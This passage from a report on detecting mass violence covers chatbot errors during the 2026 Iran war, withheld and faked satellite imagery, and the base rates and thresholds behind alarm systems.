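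Similar errors continued in 2026. Factnameh reports in *Grok Amplifies Misinformation as Users Turn to it for Iran War* that after the war with Iran began on 28 February, Grok misidentified the time and place of footage and gave inconsistent answers in Persian and English. In February, Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, began asking Grok, ChatGPT and several Gemini models about claims it was about to check, and it found 39 major errors in five months. Grok mistook a 2022 fire in Saudi Arabia for one in Tel Aviv. ChatGPT said that a video of a fire in Glasgow matched footage of a burning building in Tel Aviv. It gave a street name and a date in October 2024, and these details might have made a person checking the answer trust it more.

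The 39 errors cannot be converted into an error rate because Full Fact did not publish how many questions it asked. OpenAI objected that the charity had used a developer channel instead of ordinary ChatGPT, and had supplied links to posts instead of the images. Google said that the Gemini models were out of date and that its website debunked the same claims when the company retried them. But by then fact-checkers had published their findings, which a chatbot with search can look up. Full Fact found that several models corrected their answers once its articles appeared, although Grok continued to describe a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant as real.

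The audits disagree on how common these errors are:

| Audit | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, August 2025 | False claims in the news, ten chatbots | Repeated the claim in 35% of answers, up from 18% a year earlier |
| NewsGuard, April 2026 | Ten false claims about the Iran war, one chatbot (Mistral's Le Chat) | Error rate of 50% in English, 56.6% in French |
| NPR and NewsGuard, July 2026 | 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran, six chatbots | Debunked about three-quarters |

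NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) attributes the rise in false answers to live search. Over the same year, the share of questions that chatbots declined to answer fell from 31% to zero, as they began to draw on search results, including propaganda sites. The Le Chat figures are hard to apply to ordinary use because some of the prompts asked the chatbot to repeat a falsehood, according to The Decoder's *Mistral's Le Chat spreads Iran war disinformation*.

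NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports the most encouraging result. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, all six chatbots rejected the premise. They also left falsehoods unchallenged less often than the first page of ordinary search results did. Designers of a warning system should therefore not assume that a person with a search engine would do better. But the researchers ran the test in mid-July on stories dating from December 2025 onwards, so others had had time to publish corrections to many of them. Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich, whom NPR interviewed, has found that AI tools make more errors when doubtful sources are plentiful and reliable ones scarce. Sources are usually like this in the first hours of an attack.

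False premises are a particular danger for agents, because the people who instruct them rarely ask whether the background is true. A user might write "Since the invasion has closed the border, cancel Friday's deliveries", taking the invasion for granted. When Suzgun and colleagues slightly altered a fact in some of their questions, accuracy fell from 88–96% to 19–70%, depending on the chatbot. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), a summary by two of the researchers, reports that Gemini 3 Pro flagged 80% of the false premises but answered only 55% of the questions correctly. Grok 4 flagged 59% but answered 70% correctly, because its searches often found the right facts anyway. An agent may therefore notice a problem with an instruction and still carry it out wrongly.

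Researchers disagree about why chatbots that can search still make so many errors. In the BBC study, over 70% of errors came from finding the wrong page or none, and a chatbot that found the right page nearly always answered correctly. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found that conflicting pages were the main problem. The researchers reran questions that a model had answered wrongly, giving it only the pages that contained the answer. If the model then succeeded, they added the other search results back in, and the leading models often failed again. The best model, GPT-5.4, scored 70.1% with search and 48.6% without.

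The choice of questions probably explains much of the disagreement. Suzgun and colleagues asked for details from particular articles, so a model that missed the article usually got the answer wrong, whereas many of Hu and colleagues' questions came from experts who had revised them until leading models failed. A new war is likely to cause both problems, since there is little to find at first and a great deal of contradictory material soon afterwards. Choosing the newest page is not a solution, because people repost old reports and pictures as new in a crisis. Hu and colleagues point out that this shortcut works in earlier benchmarks, where nearly all the misleading pages are old.

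The order of the steps may also matter. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Fake News Short Videos*, argue that a model's initial assessment of a video can affect how it interprets the evidence it finds later. Their system uses one model to examine the video and another to search for outside evidence. It beat the next-best system by 0.7 and 2.3 percentage points in two tests, but these small gains could have come from other parts of the design.

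### Mistaking a real situation for a test or fiction

Perplexity's answer about Venezuela suggested that sensational claims of a raid probably came from misinformation or "hypothetical scenarios". Such suspicion can be reasonable, because developers test models on invented emergencies, novelists ask chatbots for help with battle scenes, and governments hold drills. Most messages about falling missiles that reach an assistant may well be fiction or exercises. An assistant that mistakes a drill for a war does little harm if it only asks about it. The opposite mistake is more dangerous, because an agent may keep sending lorries into a war zone.

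The reverse error is easier to document. Full Fact found that ChatGPT had described a video-game clip as real footage of Israel's missile defences, and a scene from an Egyptian television series as a real accident involving an Israeli soldier. Gemini 3.1 Pro, by contrast, described genuine footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates as AI-generated.

A fake picture can also show a real event. Eurovision News Spotlight's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated* used a watermark detector to show that Google's tools had produced some of the pictures that circulated after the raid. The White House had confirmed the raid. An assistant that tested only the pictures could have identified the fakes and wrongly concluded that the raid hadn't happened.

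These examples come from chatbots answering questions, so they are weak evidence of how often an agent connected to live systems would mistake real signs of war for a simulation. Searching can confirm that a war has begun, but not that a particular message comes from it, because a test or a fraudulent message can include details from the news. The agent has good reason to ask the operator, who usually knows whether a test is running.

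### What an assistant should do on suspicion

At a minimum, an assistant can say that it is unsure. In June 2025, users asked Grok about a rumour that an Iranian general was an Israeli agent and safe in Israel. DFRLab found that in more than 170 answers, Grok consistently replied that it could not verify the claim. Such an answer leaves people free to look elsewhere, but CJR warns that a confident denial of a real attack may persuade them that someone has deceived them.

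An assistant's caution is useful only if it applies to cases the assistant would otherwise get wrong. When Yao and colleagues had models judge 47 complete stories written by GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo declined to judge ten of them and GPT-4o declined two. GPT-4 Turbo made only one fewer wrong judgement than GPT-4o (eight against nine), but seven fewer correct ones. An assistant also has to express its doubt where readers will notice it. In one answer in NPR's test, Meta AI repeated a false story about Ukrainian soldiers in France and mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation.

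Directing a frightened user to official warnings gives them something to act on. Civil-defence agencies know where the shelters are and which roads are open, and the advice does little harm if the suspicion proves wrong. This approach works best for air raids and foreign invasions. A government whose own soldiers are attacking a village is unlikely to warn the villagers, so the lack of an official warning should not reassure anyone.

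For an agent at work, telling the operator is usually the most useful step. The operator can ring the port, may know that the messages belong to an exercise, and is responsible for what happens next. The objections to telling the operator are stronger when the evidence comes from someone's private conversation or documents. People in a war zone might stop using an assistant that reports what they write, and the operator may itself be on one side of the conflict. Operators would also learn to ignore the warnings if false alarms were frequent. A sensible compromise is for the operator to tell users beforehand what the assistant will pass on, and for the assistant to pass on only what the operator needs to check the evidence.

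An assistant should not contact the authorities or the public on its own judgement, because chatbots have often confirmed false reports. The same model may also be running in thousands of places, so one convincing fake could cause every copy to cancel deliveries or issue warnings at once. Anyone able to message an agent could try to trigger this deliberately. The argument for letting an assistant act alone is that if shells are falling and nobody answers, people could die while it waits for permission. Supporters of more independence would first need to measure how often an agent raises false alarms in ordinary work.

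Holding back the next lorry while asking the operator is easier to defend, because the operator can reverse the decision. But if the agent is booking buses for an evacuation, a pause could leave people stranded, so the operator has to decide in advance which tasks the agent may stop and which it must continue.

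## Evidence that is hidden, withheld or fabricated

People who commit mass violence can deliberately create gaps in the evidence. Earthquakes and floods also knock out phones, and cloud sometimes hides the damage from satellites, but those gaps are accidental. Governments and companies can hold back images of a war, and anyone can circulate false ones.

Deliberate gaps in the evidence reduce detection more than random ones because they occur just when there is something to find. Suppose a detector recognises 80% of the attacks for which it has a usable image. If it has usable images for 90% of weeks, regardless of whether an attack happens, it finds 72% of attacks. If concealment and restrictions reduce that to 50% in weeks with attacks, it finds only 40%. A test that includes only attacks with good images, as the burn-scar test in Sudan did, would still measure a detection rate of 80%.

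### Concealment

Even in the sharpest commercial satellite images, an adult lying on the ground is only about four to six pixels long. Perpetrators can also bury or burn the bodies within a day or two, before a satellite takes a clear picture. But digging and burning leave traces too. After Bosnian Serb forces murdered about 8,000 men and boys from Srebrenica in July 1995, they dug up several mass graves with machinery and moved the remains elsewhere. Aerial photographs later helped investigators date the digging.

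A building-damage detector would probably miss a new grave, and a general change detector would show only disturbed soil. A drainage trench or an ordinary cemetery during an epidemic can look much the same in an image. A series of dated images can show when the digging happened, but it usually takes witnesses or an excavation to establish what is in the ground.

Communications shutdowns mainly affect systems that read text. CJR's *Blind Spots* (2026) reports that after an uprising began in Iran in December 2025, the government blocked most Western media and imposed a near-total communications blackout. During the war that followed, Gulf governments detained dozens of people while trying to suppress images of Iranian drone attacks. Such measures look like calm in a text detector's output. A simple check is to count everything that normally comes out of the region, including football results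 and market prices. If those have disappeared too, the fall in reports of violence is not evidence that violence has fallen.

Attackers can also look up the weather forecast and the orbits of most satellites. India hid its preparations for nuclear tests in 1998 partly by working at night and putting equipment back in place before American satellites passed. It is harder to establish whether anyone has timed a massacre to coincide with cloud cover, because optical images would miss those attacks. Radar and seismometers can fill some of these gaps. Software has to record a cloudy day as "no data", because if it carries the previous day's result forward, the map could show a village as intact when it has been hidden by cloud for a week.

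Perpetrators sometimes supply the evidence themselves. *Satellite Image Does Not Show Recent Blood in Sudan's El Fasher* (Abo Marq, 2025) notes that most accounts of the atrocities in that city surfaced through videos, many of them filmed and circulated by fighters of the Rapid Support Forces (RSF). The fighters may stop posting such footage once they realise that prosecutors are collecting it, and a system that counts videos would then register a decline in violence even if the violence continued. Fighters can also strip the metadata, the record of time and place that a phone stores with each file. But large platforms routinely remove metadata from uploads, so its absence is not suspicious. When metadata is missing, investigators match buildings, hills and shadows in the video to satellite images, and old images are often good enough.

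### Images that companies and governments hold back

In 2026 the most serious loss of images came from Planet Labs, the American company that runs the PlanetScope satellite constellation. Planet normally delivers images to customers within hours, according to ETV Bharat's *US Satellite Company Planet Labs Announces Blackout On Middle East War Pics* (2026). After the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, it restricted its images of the region in three stages, according to CJR.

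Free European images have been delayed for shorter periods. Hunterbrook's *EU Restricts Public Access to Satellite Imagery Over Red Sea* documented one delay in April 2025. Williams (2026) documented another in *EU Satellite Imagery Delayed Over Gaza and Parts of West Bank* for Bellingcat, a group that investigates conflicts using public sources. According to Libnanews' *Satellite images* (2026), the European Commission confirmed in November that restrictions existed but would not say where.

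| Images | Area | Start | Delay | Reason given or suspected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel-2 | Red Sea | April 2025 | 24–48 hours at a time | Possibly to stop Houthi forces targeting ships |
| Planet | Gulf states and nearby conflict zones, but not Iran | 6 March 2026 | 4 days | Safety of allied forces and civilians |
| Planet | The same, plus Iran and allied bases | 9 March 2026 | 14 days | The same |
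| Sentinel-1 and Sentinel-2 | Gaza, part of the West Bank, Israel and the eastern Mediterranean | 28 March 2026 | About 24 hours | Protecting European interests from threats |
| Planet | The area of the 14-day delay | 4 April 2026, for images from 9 March on | Indefinite, with case-by-case exceptions | Request from the US government |
| Sentinel-1 and Sentinel-2 | Gulf of Oman | July 2026 | 24 hours | Security, at US request |

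The EU published its decision on the Gulf of Oman and declared it void two weeks later, according to Digi24's *CE limitează accesul la imaginile din satelit ale unor zone*. Bellingcat's October analysis still listed those waters among the affected areas. Planet's policy has also been hard to follow. SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) reported in July that the company had restored its Middle East imagery. But Euronews' *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (2026) described restrictions at the end of November that also affected Gaza and southern Lebanon, so the restoration was either partial or temporary.

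Vantor, formerly Maxar, the other large American supplier, told journalists that it was following its own long-standing policy, not a government request. According to The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images*, Vantor can limit who orders new pictures and who buys existing ones. Customers can also shut others out. Jamon Van Den Hoek of Conflict Ecology told the geographer Deen Sharp in an interview about embargoes in which an unknown buyer has already bought exclusive rights to all images of a conflict area. He said this has happened in Ukraine and Gaza, and that most people in the field assume the buyers are defence or intelligence agencies.

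There is a case for delaying the release of images, since a fresh image of an air base can help someone attack it, but the case for withholding them indefinitely is much weaker. Sam Lair, a weapons proliferation researcher whom CJR interviewed, thinks a two-week delay solves the targeting problem and suspects that embarrassment explains any longer restriction. CJR found no evidence that Iran had used images from American suppliers, and Iran has its own satellite images and access to Chinese ones. Monitors have fewer alternatives, so they probably lose more from the restrictions than the Iranian armed forces do.

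Reporters had already used prompt satellite images to investigate a missile strike on a girls' school in the Iranian city of Minab, which killed about 175 people on 28 February. GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists' Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026) describes how they used the images to show that a precision weapon had hit the school, and videos to identify the weapon as an American Tomahawk. President Trump denied US involvement, but news organisations later reported that a US military investigation had reached the same conclusion as the reporters. Carlos Gonzalez of Bellingcat told GIJN that a delay in getting images mainly affects how certain investigators can be early on.

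How much a delay in releasing images affects an automated system depends on how quickly the system needs them. The Sudan fire detector needs fresh PlanetScope images, so it would have been useless in Iran from April 2026. An extra day matters little to a damage map that pools three months of Sentinel-1 radar images, but it roughly doubles the reporting time of a system that normally reports within a day. Delays can also differ within a city. Images of the two halves of Hebron, in the West Bank, from 26 October 2026 became available at different times, so an automatic map made in between could have shown new damage in one half and none in the other.

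When satellite images are withheld, a damage map stops changing, which is easy to mistake for peace. Analysts can catch this by comparing the list of satellite passes with the images delivered, much as Bellingcat compared capture times with publication times. Downloading images promptly also helps, because they may later disappear. Hvylya's *Planet Labs extends satellite blackout over Middle East* cites a researcher who told *The Economist* that pictures of Iran's coast had disappeared a day after he viewed them.

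Images from a second supplier can fill part of the gap, even if that supplier is partisan, as long as someone checks them. When Iran published satellite pictures of damage to American bases, *Washington Post* reporters compared them with the last available Planet images and with newer, lower-resolution ones from Copernicus, the EU programme that runs the Sentinel satellites. This suggested that the Iranian pictures were genuine. The reporters counted 217 damaged or destroyed structures and 11 pieces of equipment at 15 American sites. Ten of the structures were visible in older Planet images but missing from Iran's release, so one side's pictures can be genuine and still give an incomplete account.

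Coarser satellite images cannot fully replace the restricted ones. *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026) summarises a *New York Times* report that the restrictions make it harder to identify what kind of building was destroyed and which weapon was used. Whether an attack looks like a war crime often depends on those details.

Public programmes that could reduce dependence on companies are losing funding. The Trump administration has defunded the next mission in NASA's Landsat series and told the agency to study whether commercial operators could take it over, CJR reports. If they did, Landsat's free images, which go back to 1972, might come under the same pressures as Planet's. In 2025 the US State Department also ended its support for the Conflict Observatory, under which Yale's Humanitarian Research Lab had traced Ukrainian children deported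 to Russia.

### Fabricated images

Early in the Iran war, *Tehran Times*, a newspaper linked to the Iranian state, posted two satellite images that supposedly showed an American radar in Qatar before and after its destruction. DW's *Fact check* (2026) found that the first was a genuine Google Earth image of an American naval base in Bahrain, dated 10 February 2025. The second was an AI-altered copy in which buildings had changed shape but the vehicles were in exactly the same positions. Summers (2026), in *Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media*, adds that Google's detection tool found SynthID, an invisible watermark that the company's AI tools put into images they generate.

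A change detector would probably have given a strong damage signal at the radar for this pair. A better test is to compare the rest of the scene. In real images taken more than a year apart, cars, shadows and vegetation differ almost everywhere. If a pair shows heavy damage in one spot and hardly any change in the car park beside it, the second image is probably an edited copy of the first. Software could flag such pairs, though a forger who knew about the test could also move the cars in the edited image.

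Detectors that take images directly from a supplier are largely protected from this kind of forgery. The risk is greater for systems that read posts, including the chatbots that confirmed faked footage of Tel Aviv as real. The most reliable check for these systems is to ask the named supplier whether it took the picture and when. Taipei Times (2026) gives an example from Niger, where pictures appeared to show the passenger terminal at Niamey airport on fire after an attack by militants. Vantor's own images helped confirm that the pictures were fake.

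Fabricated images can also come from accounts impersonating real suppliers. An account on X used the name and logo of MizarVision, a Chinese satellite-intelligence company, to post images of burning oil tanks at Ras Laffan in Qatar. The real company had already announced that it had no account on X. The plumes in the picture were nearly identical copies of one another, pasted over a real tank layout.

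Independent physical evidence would also help in a case like this, because a forger who can make a convincing image in minutes cannot easily plant matching signals in the records of a thermal satellite and several countries' seismometers. Several large oil fires should appear in VIIRS thermal data on a clear night. Gas plants burn off waste gas in peacetime, so a single hot spot at one proves little, and much more heat than usual would be stronger evidence. Finding no extra heat would count against the picture but would not refute it, since VIIRS missed both fires at the Tuapse refinery.

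Watermarks and AI-detection software are less conclusive. The SynthID watermark appears only in images made with tools that apply it, so an image without it may still be fake. One detection tool gave only a 73% confidence score that another false picture of burning oil fields was AI-generated, although the picture had a visible Gemini watermark. DW also warns that such tools produce false positives.

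Like the faked pictures of Maduro's capture, the forged radar images were about a real event. Iran had attacked the naval base in Bahrain, and genuine satellite images showed damage there. DW also points out that fabricated images fill the gap left by restrictions on real ones. The restrictions make fabrications harder to refute as well, because a supplier that is withholding its pictures may be unwilling to publish the one that would disprove a fake. The supplier could still say whether a circulating image is its own without revealing anything useful for targeting.

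### Old and misread images

People can pass off old footage as new without altering it. PolitiFact found X users presenting a 2015 explosion at a chemical warehouse in Tianjin, China, as a scene from the Iran war. A system that takes the date of a post as the date of the event would record the explosion as a new attack. A reverse image search, which looks for earlier copies of a picture, catches many of these cases, but only if an earlier copy is online and indexed.

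Satellite images can mislead in the same way, because publishers often leave out the date. The analyst who collected 1,000 published images for E-International Relations found that many lacked either a date or an exact location. In September 2026, viral posts said that Google had updated its pictures of ruined districts in Gaza. Godin (2026) explains in *Viral Google Maps Images Shared Widely This Week Show Gaza Ruins* that the pictures were genuine but not entirely new. Bellingcat obtained more recent ones to see what had changed since.

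Two misread images spread after the RSF captured El Fasher on 26 October 2025 and Yale's lab reported what appeared to be bodies and bloodstains in satellite images of the city. One supposedly showed pools of blood in the sand, visible from space. Abo Marq traced it to the archive of the news agency AFP and to the *Washington Post*, which had credited it to Maxar. It showed fire and smoke at the Zamzam displacement camp outside El Fasher on 16 April, more than six months earlier. A fire detector would have been right to flag the image in April, but people who later shared it as evidence of blood were wrong about the date, the place and the meaning of the colour.

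The other image came from Google Maps and appeared to show bodies around a pool of blood at Kumia, south of El Fasher. A TikTok video about it had nearly 10 million views within days, according to EBU Spotlight's *Sudan's 'forgotten war' sparks fake viral content*. The National's *Livestock, not mass grave* (2025) dates the image to 16 March 2024. Benjamin Strick, an open-source investigator, identified the place as a watering hole and the shapes as animals. Nathaniel Raymond, who runs the Yale lab, told Thai PBS that they were cattle.

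The stain was there before the war, since the same dark-red patch appears in an image from 27 March 2022. Software trained to spot body-sized shapes beside red ground in a single picture could easily have made the same mistake as the TikTok users. A change detector comparing images from 2022 and 2024 should not have flagged the stain, though it might have flagged the animals, because they move. Such mistakes happen when people or software lack information about ordinary land use, and that information is scarcest for remote places. Van Den Hoek believes that the false claims about this image probably drew more attention on social media than the well-documented massacres in El Fasher.

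### Silence as a signal

If attackers destroy evidence and cut communications, the loss of the usual signals may itself be a clue. A clinic that sends figures every Monday may miss two weeks, or a village's phones may stop connecting. How much this reveals depends on how much more often silence follows an attack than occurs without one:

$$L = \frac{P(\text{silence} \mid \text{attack})}{P(\text{silence} \mid \text{no attack})}$$

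Silence carries no information when *L* = 1, because it is then as likely in peacetime as during an attack. Suppose phones go quiet in 60% of attacks. If they also fail in 5% of peaceful weeks, *L* is 12, and silence is a useful clue. If fuel shortages shut down the masts in 40% of peaceful weeks, *L* is only 1.5. When a government switches off the phone network across a whole region, every village goes quiet whether or not it was attacked, so silence cannot show which ones need help.

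Missing satellite images are an even poorer clue. When Van Den Hoek's group wanted to map damage in Khartoum, it found almost no pre-war Sentinel-1 images of the city. The gap covered a stretch of Africa, apparently because the mission gave priority to Europe. A system that treated missing images as suspicious would have flagged peaceful areas along with Sudan. Deliberate restrictions on images usually come too late to reveal a new war. Planet announced its first delay in releasing images six days after the strikes on Iran began, when they were already widely known.

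Silence is most informative when similar sources nearby carry on as usual, as with towns that go dark. Such a silence can justify making a phone call or ordering a satellite image, but it doesn't show how many people died or who killed them. Attackers who know that someone is watching for silence can leave the network on.

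## From signals to an alarm: base rates, combined evidence, thresholds and tests

Before a heat reading, a tremor or a news report can trigger an alarm, someone has to decide how strong it must be, which other signals must support it and who will receive the alarm. These decisions should depend heavily on how rare mass violence is among the places the system monitors.

### How a good detector can be wrong most of the time

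Suppose a detector has recall *r* and false-alarm rate *f*, and the base rate is *b*. Real events make up a share *b* of all cases, and the detector flags a fraction *r* of them. The remaining 1 − *b* are peaceful, and it flags a fraction *f* of those by mistake. Precision is the share of real events among everything it flags:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,b}{r\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

Mueller and colleagues give an example with 100,000 image patches, of which 1,000 show destruction. A detector with 90% recall and a 15% false-alarm rate correctly flags 900 patches and wrongly flags 14,850, so its precision is below 6%. On a sample with equal numbers of destroyed and intact patches, the same detector would have a precision of 86%.

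The formula also gives an idea of how the Ukrainian radar tool might perform outside its test. Judging by the results, about 35% of the test cases were damaged, whereas the tool estimates that 2.7% of buildings in Ukraine as a whole were likely damaged. With that base rate, and the recall (46.5%) and false-alarm rate (2.7%) that Dietrich and colleagues measured at the stricter threshold, precision would be about 32% instead of 90%. The 32% is a calculation from the published figures, not a result the team reports.

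It is only an illustration, because the national 2.7% is itself a count of the tool's alarms. If a detector flags a share *a* of all cases, the true share of damaged ones should be

$$b = \frac{a - f}{r - f}$$

Here *a* and *f* both happen to be 2.7%, so the formula gives zero, which cannot be right after two years of shelling. The test's error rates therefore cannot apply unchanged to the national map, which followed different rules. In the test, the team took the highest score among nine pixels around each marked place. For the map, it averaged the scores over each building and discarded buildings that the model had already flagged in the year before the invasion, but gave the rest eight three-month periods in which to pass the threshold.

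False alarms still affect the map. Dietrich's team compared it with the World Bank's regional estimates of damage costs. The two agreed fairly well near the fighting, but the map showed considerably more damage than the Bank's estimates in regions far from the front, where the team thinks construction and other peaceful changes dominate.

Ballinger's t-test, the simpler radar method, provides measured examples of the same effect. PyPI's *Pixel-Wise T-Test*, the software's download page, gives results for 23 places, including these four in Ukraine:

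| Place | Buildings damaged | AUC | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mariupol | 31.4% | 73.9% | 85.6% | 60.8% |
| Chernihiv | 3.3% | 86.6% | 44.0% | 53.5% |
| Okhtyrka | 0.40% | 89.3% | 40.8% | 76.3% |
| Kremenchuk | 0.11% | 92.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

Kremenchuk has the highest AUC of all 23 places, yet more than 97% of the alarms there were false. AUC does not reveal this problem because it does not depend on the base rate. The page's accuracy figures, which seem to weight buildings by area, imply that the detector wrongly flagged only about 0.6% of the undamaged building area in Kremenchuk, compared with about half in Mariupol. Precision was still far higher in Mariupol because so much more of the city was damaged.

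Precision can be high even when the base rate is low if the false-alarm rate is small relative to the base rate, as in Okhtyrka, where the detector raised very few false alarms. Both towns had so few damaged buildings, about 30 in Kremenchuk and 64 in Okhtyrka, that a handful of large ones could have changed the results.

Outbreaks of mass violence are much rarer than damaged buildings in a country at war. In a hypothetical example, a system checks 10,000 districts every day for unusual heat, and mass violence begins in one of them each week, so there is one real onset in 70,000 checks. With a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of only 0.1%, the system raises 70 false alarms a week and an average of 0.9 correct ones, so its precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is about 1.3%. For half of its alarms to be correct at the same recall, it could raise only one false alarm in roughly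 78,000 checks.

### Combining signals

Requiring a second kind of signal is usually easier than improving one detector that much. Suppose the invented system also tracks phone activity, which drops sharply in 80% of attacks, whether or not the heat detector detects them, and on 1% of peaceful days. The effect of adding this signal depends on how it is combined with the heat signal and on whether the two tend to produce false alarms on the same days.

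| Rule for raising an alarm | Real onsets flagged per week | False alarms per week | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat alone | 0.90 | 70 | 1.3% |
| Heat and quiet phones, with unrelated false alarms | 0.72 | 0.7 | 51% |
| Heat and quiet phones, where 30% of false heat alarms coincide with quiet phones | 0.72 | 21 | 3% |
| Heat or quiet phones, with unrelated false alarms | 0.98 | 769 | 0.1% |

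The ratio *L*, used earlier to judge what silence reveals, works for any signal, and statisticians call it the likelihood ratio. For heat it is 0.9/0.001, or 900, and for quiet phones 0.8/0.01, or 80. Each ratio multiplies the odds of an attack, meaning the probability that there is one divided by the probability that there isn't. With *A* for an attack, *H* for heat, *S* for silence and a bar for "no attack", the full rule is

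$$\frac{P(A \mid H,S)}{P(\bar{A} \mid H,S)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(\bar{A})} \times \frac{P(H \mid A)}{P(H \mid \bar{A})} \times \frac{P(S \mid A,H)}{P(S \mid \bar{A},H)}$$

The odds start at about 1 to 70,000. Heat raises them to about 1 to 78, and quiet phones to about even.

The last fraction includes *H* on both lines because the system checks the phone data only after it has found heat. The ratio therefore depends on how often phones go quiet in a peaceful district with unusual heat, which may be much more often than on an ordinary peaceful day. A wildfire can heat the ground and burn the power line that feeds a phone mast. If phones go quiet in 30% of the false heat alarms, the likelihood ratio falls from 80 to 2.7, and the second signal adds very little evidence.

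Designers can estimate this overlap before relying on the combination, without first checking which alarms were real. Nearly all heat alarms are false, so the share of all heat alarms that coincide with quiet phones is close to the share among false ones. The invented system would produce about 3,700 heat alarms a year, enough to tell a 1% overlap from a 30% one.

Earthquakes are the worst case of a single peaceful event setting off several detectors. An earthquake shakes seismometers, flattens buildings, cuts off power and phones, and fills the news with words such as "killed" and "destroyed". Five detectors may then agree without adding much evidence of an attack. Signals combine best when no single peaceful event would produce them all. For example, harvesting can cause false alarms in radar data, and a quarry blast can cause them in seismic data, but neither is likely to cause both.

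Copied news reports create the same problem. Suppose a report of a massacre is 20 times as likely to appear if the massacre happened as if it did not, and the odds beforehand are 1 to 1,000. One report raises the probability of a massacre to about 2%. Three independent reports would multiply the odds by 8,000 and raise the probability to 89%. But if two of the outlets copied the third, the probability remains about 2%. Software should therefore trace reports back to their original witnesses or documents before counting them. A second outlet's report adds evidence only if the outlet did some checking of its own.

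Neighbouring detections from one sensor are not independent either. Ballinger (2024), in *Open Access Battle Damage Detection via Pixel-Wise T-Test on Sentinel-1 Imagery*, found that the typical false alarm was 31 metres from a damaged building, whereas the typical building correctly left unflagged was 175 metres from one. A radar pixel can straddle two buildings, and a blast may damage a neighbouring wall in a way that analysts cannot see from above. Ten flagged houses in one street may all be due to one collapsed block, so a system should not count them as ten independent pieces of evidence.

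Such errors do little harm when the aim is to find attacks, because they still lead an analyst to the right street. When Ballinger scored the detector on 500-metre squares instead of single buildings, its F1 score rose from 0.52 to 0.79. Part of that rise is again a base-rate effect, since more than half of the squares contained damage.

The absence of a signal also has a likelihood ratio. At the stricter threshold, Dietrich's tool misses more than half of all damage, so if it does not flag a building, the odds that the building is damaged fall only by about half.

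### Choosing a threshold from the costs

Suppose a system has turned its signals into a probability *p* that an attack is under way. Let *M* be the harm that a prompt alarm would prevent if the attack is real, and *F* the harm that a false alarm would do. On average, raising the alarm does more good than harm if *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, which means

$$p > \frac{F}{F + M}$$

If missing an attack is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1%, and the heat alarms in the invented example just pass it with a precision of 1.3%. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%.

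A low threshold suits a first-stage trigger, because a false alarm leads only to buying an image or using some of a reviewer's time. Ballinger proposes using his detector to "tip and cue" manual assessments by selecting the places people should examine. He gives a price of about $23 per square kilometre for a new high-resolution satellite image, so one covering 100 square kilometres would cost about $2,300. Ordering one for each of the 71 weekly heat alarms would cost about $163,000 a week, or $181,000 for every real onset found. If the system first discarded heat alarms in places where phones had not gone quiet, the cost would fall to about $4,500 per onset, assuming the two signals' false alarms were independent. But the system would then miss a fifth of the onsets that heat alone had found.

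A public alarm needs a much higher threshold, because people may act on it before anyone can withdraw it. The benefit of publishing at once is also smaller than it may seem, since the alternative is usually to publish a few hours later, after a check. Let *D* be the harm caused by each hour of delay if the attack is real, and *h* the number of hours that the check takes. If the check always gives the right answer, publishing immediately is better only when

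$$\frac{p}{1-p} > \frac{F}{D\,h}$$

Suppose that a false public alarm does as much harm as a 24-hour delay to a true one. If checking the evidence first takes six hours, it is better to wait unless the probability of an attack is above 80%. If the check takes three days, the threshold falls to 25%. The combined heat and phone signals give a probability of 51%, which would justify waiting six hours for a check but not three days. However, real harm seldom builds up at a steady hourly rate. A massacre may be over by the time anyone detects it, and the main reason for speed may be to warn the next village.

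Nobody can put exact numbers on these harms, and they fall on different people. False alarms damage a monitoring group's credibility, while villagers may die if an attack is missed, so a group that sets the threshold alone may well set it too high. Villagers can also suffer from false alarms, for instance if they flee across a front line. It makes sense to ask the people affected, or aid workers who know them, how many false alarms they would accept for each real attack detected.

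Designers deciding whether to lower a threshold should look at the extra alarms this would produce rather than the average quality of all alarms. For example, suppose an area has 1,000 buildings, 27 of them damaged. At the error rates from Dietrich's test, the stricter threshold would find about 13 damaged buildings and raise 26 false alarms, while the looser one would find about 23 and raise 214 false alarms. Finding the ten additional buildings would mean about 188 more false alarms.

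Dietrich and colleagues suggest starting with a high threshold to find the worst-hit areas and then lowering it to judge the extent of the damage. This works best if people lower it only within those areas, because the base rate there is much higher.

A system can extend this idea by requiring less evidence where war is already known and more everywhere else. This removes many false alarms, but Dietrich's team points out that ruling out unlikely areas also makes it harder to find unexpected destruction far from the front. A system intended to find unreported massacres could reserve some of its image orders for the highest-scoring locations outside known war zones.

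### Testing on a war that the detector has not seen

Researchers should test a detector meant for future wars on a war absent from its training data. If they mix images from every war and pick test images at random, the detector may do better because it trained on the same streets, building styles or lighting. Mueller's team put each patch of ground in either the training data or the test data, never both. Dietrich's team trained on four areas and tested on the other 14, but all 18 were in Ukraine. Atwal and colleagues acknowledge that their small number of sites in Sudan may limit how far their results apply elsewhere.

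*BRIGHT* (2025) measures how much worse a detector performs on a new event. It contains high-resolution satellite images from 14 events. Most are natural disasters such as earthquakes and wildfires, and one is the war in Ukraine. The images come in pairs, with an optical image from before the event and a radar image from after it. The researchers trained seven neural networks to label every pixel as background, intact building, damaged building or destroyed building.

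They scored each category by dividing the area where the network's label and the correct label overlapped by the total area covered by either. The score is 100% for a perfect map and falls with both misses and false alarms. Each range in the table covers the average scores of the seven networks.

| What the networks were trained on | All 14 events | Ukraine |
|---|---|---|
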